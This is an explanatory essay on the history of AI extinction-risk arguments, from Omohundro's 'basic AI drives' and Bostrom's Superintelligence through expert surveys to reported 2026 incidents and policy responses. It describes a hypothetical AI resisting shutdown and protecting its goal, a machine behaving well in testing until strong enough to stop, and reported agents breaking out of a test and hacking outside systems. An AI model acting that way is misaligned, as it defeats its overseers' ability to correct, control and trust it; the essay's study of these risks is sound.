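Researchers were mostly unconvinced. In February 2009 a panel of prominent AI scientists met at Asilomar, California, on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its report described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Sympathetic outsiders had doubts too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the argument seemed to skip important steps. He asked why an advanced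 AI had to be an agent, when it might instead be a tool, like a map program that finds and displays the best route but does not drive the car.

### Why would a chess robot resist being switched off?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, supplied one of the steps that critics found missing. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that systems with very different goals would tend to behave alike in certain dangerous ways. He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis that March, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. Even without fear, greed or any other feeling, the robot would have reasons to stop people from turning it off, to acquire more computing power and to protect its goal. It can't play chess when it is off, more computing power would help it play better, and it would play less chess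 in future if someone changed its goal.

Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on and values each at one point. Letting itself be switched off is worth zero points, while resisting with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth 100 on average, so it resists. If its designers also make it subtract 200 points for any resistance, resisting is worth minus 100 on average and the robot submits. Omohundro doubted that such patches would hold in a capable system, because it would look for ways around them. A robot made averse to changing its own code, for example, might build another program to make the changes.

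Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but considered them too odd to matter in practice. He had expected audiences to accept the point and start designing safer systems. Instead, Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, people stood up red in the face and shouted that "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Dutch machine-responsibility project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a calmer objection. It argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so its goal has no meaning outside the game, and more computing power would not lead it to consider being unplugged. This is correct about chess programs, and it shows that the chess example is misleading if taken literally. But it does not settle the case of a machine that plans in the physical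 world and can reason about its off switch. Omohundro's argument therefore depends on people building such machines, which they could not do in 2008.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, joined these pieces together in *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline, the book argues as follows:

1. Machines can in principle match human intelligence and go far beyond it, and there are several routes by which people might get there.
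2. Progress depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the machine and on how hard further improvement is. Once the machine supplies most of the effort itself, it might pass from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within days or months.
3. After so fast a rise, the leading project could be so far ahead that nobody could stop its machine.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
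5. Most final goals give a machine reason to survive, keep its goals and gather resources, as Omohundro had argued. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
6. Nobody knows how to specify human values completely, and a machine may satisfy a simpler goal in a terrible way. Told to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into grins.
7. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a machine with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to bother.
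8. The default result could therefore be an existential catastrophe, and people must solve the problem of control before they build the first superintelligence, since they may not get a second attempt.

The fourth step is often misread. It is the claim that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, which removes a comfortable assumption but does not show that any actual method of building AI would produce one. The case for danger also needs the sixth step, which is a claim about engineering that better engineering might overturn.

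The second and third steps were the most disputed. The economist Robin Hanson had argued about them with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools for making tools are improving so fast that it will soon dominate most industries, and asked what evidence would persuade an investor. In his reaction to Bostrom's book, quoted in the web profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson thought machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but found it hard to accept a "local explosion" in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources outgrows everyone else in weeks.

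If Hanson is right, people will probably have time to notice and correct mistakes, which would greatly weaken the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. Many machines with slightly wrong goals could still push people aside gradually, as Moravec had feared.

Other reviewers attacked different steps. The philosopher John Searle, in the *New York Review of Books*, replied that computers have no beliefs or desires and so cannot be motivated to do anything. This seems to miss the point, since a chess program beats people without wanting to win in Searle's sense. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the sixth step exaggerated the difficulty. He suggested that a superintelligence could read the biographies of some admirable dead people, and that its makers could forbid anything those people would seriously have disapproved of. This is cleverer than it sounds, because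 it relies on the machine's own understanding instead of a written list of values, but the makers would still have to ensure that the machine was motivated to follow the instruction. Pinker, a psychologist, later complained that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That is a good criticism of many films, but Bostrom's machine is a threat because people are in the way of its goal of making paperclips, not because it wants to dominate them.

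### Into the newspapers

The book sold well, including to readers in the technology industry. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Loukides (2014) replied in *Artificial intelligence* that there were good reasons for concern about AI but that Musk had picked the wrong ones.

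The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had published a more careful warning in the *Independent* on 1 May 2014. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". If an advanced alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on, yet that was roughly how people were treating AI. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying the question, but did not claim that disaster was likely or close.

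In January 2015 one of those institutes, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter after a private conference in Puerto Rico. The letter said AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". An attached document listed topics such as unemployment, the law on driverless cars, autonomous weapons, software security and, in the longer term, keeping control of very capable machines. The letter itself did not mention extinction or call for limits on AI development, but CNET reported that experts had signed it "to protect mankind from machines".

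The letter's mildness helps explain why Yann LeCun signed it along with Hawking and Musk, though he has never shared their fears. The signatures therefore show broad agreement that safety deserved research, but are little evidence of how many researchers expected a catastrophe. As a result of the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded the first large round of grants for research on AI safety.

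In "Machine intelligence, part 1", a blog post of February 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Altman recommended Bostrom's book and repeated its central point, that a machine need not be evil to wipe people out if its goals require the resources they use. He wrote that people who agreed about the danger but assumed it was very far off were guilty of "sloppy, dangerous thinking". In part 2, a week later, he asked governments to regulate the technology, for instance by requiring human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement. That December he co-founded OpenAI to build such machines safely. This follows from Vinge's argument about competition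 if one believes that somebody will build them anyway, though it may seem inconsistent with his warning.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. This became the sceptics' most quoted line. Ng explained that it would be terrible if people on Mars one day died of pollution, as they might, but nobody had landed there yet, so he did not know how to work on the problem productively. His objection was about whether useful work was possible yet, though people often take it as a claim about dates. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. His comparison, unlike Ng's, treats the effort to build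 human-level AI as already under way. The roboticist Brooks agreed with Ng that nobody was close. He thought human-level AI was possible in principle but much further away than most pundits believed, and wondered whether people were clever enough to build it at all.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who ran a bookmarking website, made the fullest case against the worry in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. He conceded that the argument was hard to fault step by step, but attacked it in two ways, starting with its assumptions about intelligence. He pointed out that Hawking would have struggled to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, so being far cleverer than another creature does not guarantee control over it. He added that very intelligent people can be lazy, and that a clever machine might not try to improve itself. He also argued that human ability depends on a long childhood and a whole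 society, which a lone program would lack.

Cegłowski also thought the belief flattered programmers by making them the most important people in history, and distracted them from the harm that companies and governments already do with surveillance and machine learning. This doesn't refute the argument, which could be sound even if it attracts conceited people, but it is sensible to be suspicious of reasoning that nobody can test and that makes those who accept it feel important. Cegłowski's examples weaken the claim that superintelligence would take over quickly more than the claim that it could be dangerous, since people sometimes fail to move a cat but still decide where cats live and how many there are.

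### What did the experts think?

By this time both sides were appealing to expert opinion. The main evidence was a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent if science continued without major disruption. Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

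| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

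Respondents gave "on balance bad" another 13 percent, so Müller and Bostrom reported a chance of about one in three that the result would be bad or extremely bad. But two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AI theory or AGI, and they presumably took the subject more seriously than most. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, though there were only 29 of them. Their estimate of 8 percent is less than half the headline figure, but still remarkably high for experts judging the chance that their own work will cause a catastrophe.

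Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the sample unrepresentative and organised his own poll. In March 2016 the AAAI asked its 193 fellows, all distinguished researchers, a single question about when people would achieve superintelligence. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni's article in *MIT Technology Review* that September was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

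Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine in November that the poll could not support the headline, because it had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Three quarters of the fellows expected it to arrive eventually, and Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date. Etzioni had also left out the part of the earlier survey that asked about danger, in which more than half of respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 percent or higher.

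Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, and the two surveys' results conflict less than either side implied. The median most-cited author in the earlier survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and gave even odds that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, the same answer as someone who expected superintelligence in 2500. Etzioni did show that hardly any leading researchers thought superintelligence was near. Whether that made it safe to wait depended on how long preparation would take, which neither survey covered.

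### The view in 2022

Over the next six years, part of the concern became ordinary research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, avoided superintelligence almost entirely and discussed accidents, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and learns to close its eyes. Researchers could run experiments on such problems, which partly answered Ng. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 68 percent of the 524 respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. "Safety" here included making ordinary systems reliable, so wanting more of it did not imply a fear of extinction. In the ESPAI surveys of 2016 and 2022, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5 percent.

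Meanwhile, the people most worried about AI had begun to disagree with each other. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity would almost certainly fail to prevent a catastrophe. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published that year, accepted that misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, but called his record of technological forecasting "at best fairly mixed" and argued that he was too confident. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

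## What happened when scientists and company leaders warned the public, from 2023 to 2026?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 open letter had recommended research, published a far more demanding one. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

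Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter calling for a pause, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. No leading company paused. Sam Altman, by then the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk had registered a new AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary on 30 March about his prediction that everyone would die, people in the room laughed.

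### One sentence, many signatures

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google at the age of 75. He told the paper he had once thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Hinton was hard to dismiss as an outsider, since he had helped to invent the methods behind the new systems. But Yann LeCun had also helped to invent them and was not persuaded, so observers could not settle the matter by relying on expertise alone.

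The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter appeal on 30 May. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. Leaving them out also made the statement easy to sign, since signatories didn't have to stop doing anything. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that the companies' leaders took extinction seriously enough to say so in public, but little evidence of what they were prepared to give up.

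Critics complained that talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing. But governments responded quickly. In July 2023 seven companies voluntarily promised the White House, among other things, to let outside experts test their systems before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

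President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told another summit, in Paris, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". California's governor vetoed one safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

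### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In April 2025 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published the most developed alternative to the warnings, a long essay called "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they meant that people can and should keep control of AI, as they have with other tools, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They did not mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

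Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a new method from building useful products, and both of these from the slow process by which people and institutions change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the whole factory around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in the same way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. A model that does very well in tests may therefore change little for years.

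Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People are powerful largely because of their technology, and they will have AI tools of their own. The two doubt that any machine could do much better than well-trained humans at some tasks that matter for taking control, such as predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because the world is too unpredictable or people too stubborn.

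Narayanan and Kapoor think the owners of a machine that takes its goal too literally would notice the problem long before giving it any serious power, since it would first have to perform reliably in less important jobs. Engineers already have ways of limiting what an untrustworthy component can do, such as restricted permissions, constant monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and none of these requires the component to have good goals. So they prefer to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

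The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI research, where a few companies build the tools, use them immediately and do not have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection, arguing that research also depends on real-world experience, which a company cannot speed up at will. Their argument about control depends on owners being careful. If companies under pressure from competitors give AI agents wide permissions before testing them properly, the cut-offs and restrictions are not applied in practice.

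### A book and a proposed ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took the opposite position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every human will die. In their view, training does not let engineers choose a system's motives. They compare it to evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes, after which humans invented contraception and sugar-free sweeteners. A superintelligence could end up with goals equally far from what its makers intended, and people would be an obstacle to them.

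Yudkowsky and Soares asked for an international treaty to halt the work. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and won praise from readers including the actor Stephen Fry and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Reviewers were divided. Perhaps the most useful objection came from the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares move too easily from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect to the claim that they will be catastrophic. Evolution could not inspect its products or correct them along the way, while AI developers can do both to some extent. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer, like Bostrom's argument, depends on the claim that there would be no second chance.

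On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement of about 30 words. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

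Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement, which would have required their companies to change course. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump White House, objected that it was too vague to turn into policy. The difficulty is real, because a legislator would need to know which training runs count as developing superintelligence, and scientists might struggle to agree that a machine is safe before anyone has built it. The signatories named the conditions for lifting a ban but did not say how to enforce one.

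### The week of 7 September 2026

The events that brought the subject to general attention began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, without being told to, broke out of a test that should have been secure and attacked Hugging Face. Other companies had similar but less serious incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about hacking.

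Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X, he accused both companies of rushing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that their own teams sincerely believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes the post.

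Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hinton then told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

Newspapers tended to combine these remarks, but Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon described what his colleagues thought could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent risk over ten years would come to about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation that others could check. Still, a reader might reasonably be struck that the person responsible for making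 a company's AI safe would put the chance of AI killing everyone so high and keep working there. People who do so usually answer that someone will build the technology anyway and that careful people should be among the builders.

A reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he was concerned that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He was concerned about losing to China, which he thought the United States led by about a year. Members of Congress proposed new rules that week, and the European Commission called for global ones.

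### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. As recently as January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had complained that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024 (Amodei, 2026). He thought these people had warned in language that belonged to religion or science fiction, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

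By September two things had changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had done little damage, but he thought a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This prediction is more modest than extinction and easier to check, because anyone can see by September 2027 whether such an attack has happened, although its absence would not prove that one had been impossible.

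Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
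3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be the hardest. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure how fast a company's software is improving.

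Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He also defended his refusal to support a pause in 2023, arguing that nobody would have known what to do with the time. He said that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This argument has some merit, and it resembles Andrew Ng's earlier remark about overpopulation on Mars. But the signatories of 2023 had wanted the time for shared safety rules and independent audits as well as for research. The rules and audits are close to Amodei's own first two steps, and companies could have started setting them up with weaker models.

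Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. He had told his staff earlier in the week that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, and he later said that the company didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Within a few days, the three men who had competed most publicly to build powerful AI had all said that it was arriving too fast. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres.

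### "A HOAX"

Trump dismissed the warnings. On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and the other bad things people predicted were "a HOAX", and compared this to the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. A Reuters report published by Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), also quotes him as saying that the only guardrails needed were the country itself and a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. On 21 September he said that robots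 would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

The word "hoax" implies that the people giving the warning know it is false. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who gave up his job, or of Hinton, who had left his three years earlier. Trump also did not address the more limited prediction about botnets.

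His point about China deserves more attention than the insults. Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two". If the American lead is about a year, as Trump believes, the United States could not take two extra years alone and stay ahead. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on his third step, or on holding China back. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. She also asked it to require tests of leading models, with the power to block unsafe ones. Amodei also argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That depends on how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, and he gave no figure.

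### What do the companies gain from warning people?

On the day the essay came out, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. The reasoning is roughly that safety tests cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so a large one can afford them more easily. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download also cannot recall it later, and so may be unable to obey a law that lets the government withdraw unsafe models. Rules like these could therefore protect the companies that asked for them from competition.

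The Associated Press examined the companies' motives on 28 September, in a story that Hürriyet Daily News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). Its reporters pointed to the companies' political goals before the November midterm elections, and to the money the companies and their investors stood to make when their shares went on sale. By describing their own systems as dangerously powerful, the companies also seemed to be winning public favour and setting the terms on which others would judge their safety.

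The financial interest is clear. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a leaked version of Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of sincerity or hype than it looks, because companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose serious risks and have every reason to list too many.

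Amodei had anticipated the charge, writing that Anthropic had always studied risks and argued for regulation, even when people accused it of hype or of seeking rules that favoured it. In November he added that the company had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. A company with either motive would say these things, so actions that cost it money are better evidence. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which presumably made the delay easier.

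The dates of earlier warnings are a better reply to the charge that company leaders were advertising. Altman gave his warning in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei's paper on AI accidents came out years before Anthropic existed, so neither man yet had a product to advertise. People with no company to promote, from Norbert Wiener onwards, had given much the same warning. The companies may believe in the danger and also have noticed that the belief is useful to them. In that case, it is sensible to judge the warning by its evidence and any proposed law by whom it would help. People who dismiss the danger often have money at stake too, and Trump had made AI data centres central to his economic plans.

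### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six companies. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his. They agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

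- monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including measures to stop it hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord created no legal obligations, though its text allows for the signatories' measures to become law later. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord goes further than the promises of 2023 by giving company boards a definite job, but it shares their main weakness: nobody can punish a company for breaking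 it. An internal safety team is also of limited use if its superiors can ignore it. The *New York Times* reported on the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

In mid-September, Trump said the country needed no guardrails beyond itself and its president, but by the end of the month he was endorsing outside audits. During President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

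On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 9 October he called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy", although Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the order binds only the agencies. By November he was saying "superior intelligence". Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, worried that a president who describes AI as superior to people, and himself as its indispensable guardian, is claiming too much power. The new vocabulary also makes the demand of the October 2025 signatories harder to express, because they wanted to prohibit superintelligence and keep ordinary AI, and it uses nearly the same word for both.

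### Anthropic's bill and its delay

In October *Politico* published a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "a bad joke" and objected to a company writing the law that would govern it. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

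The word "imminent" matters most because a dangerous machine might hide its aims at first, as Bostrom had warned, and a government that has to show that a disaster is imminent may then get its evidence too late. But officials could use a looser test to suppress a harmless product or punish a company they disliked. Anthropic said that some of the bill's wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough, and that it would rewrite that wording.

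Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

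In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. The voluntary delay was a small part of what the signatories of 2023 had asked for, which was a six-month pause by every company.

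The delay is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says, since the company was preparing to sell shares and its rivals had made no matching promise. The delay probably has little direct effect on safety, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work were continuing.

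## Why is a familiar warning hard to repeat?

The people who warned about machine intelligence in 2026 were better placed to know than most of their predecessors, but many listeners replied that they had heard such warnings before. Jones (2026) complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, that people in the industry had been announcing "unimaginable risks" for years and that none had come to pass. The previous November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had made nearly the opposite complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wanted to answer critics who thought their work at the AI company Mechanize would destroy the world, but could find "no standard argument to respond to".

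These complaints make the warning hard to repeat, whether or not the argument for it has changed. If a speaker gives the argument that I. J. Good or Nick Bostrom gave, listeners say that it is old and that the disaster never came. If the speaker gives a new argument, based on how companies build AI now, listeners ask what became of the old one and suspect that the speaker started from the conclusion. Either reply can be fair, because an argument that has not changed in 30 years may leave out what people have learned since, and one that changes every year may never have rested on evidence. But a listener who can choose between the two replies can reject any version of the warning, including a correct one.

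### What did past forecasts get wrong?

People who call the warning stale usually cite failed predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was investigating the risks of advanced AI.

Good's predictions are among the clearest failures. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, to within a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. That was 24 years away, compared with 16 for his 1962 prediction.

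Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Some of the most quoted failed predictions are less damning in context. Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

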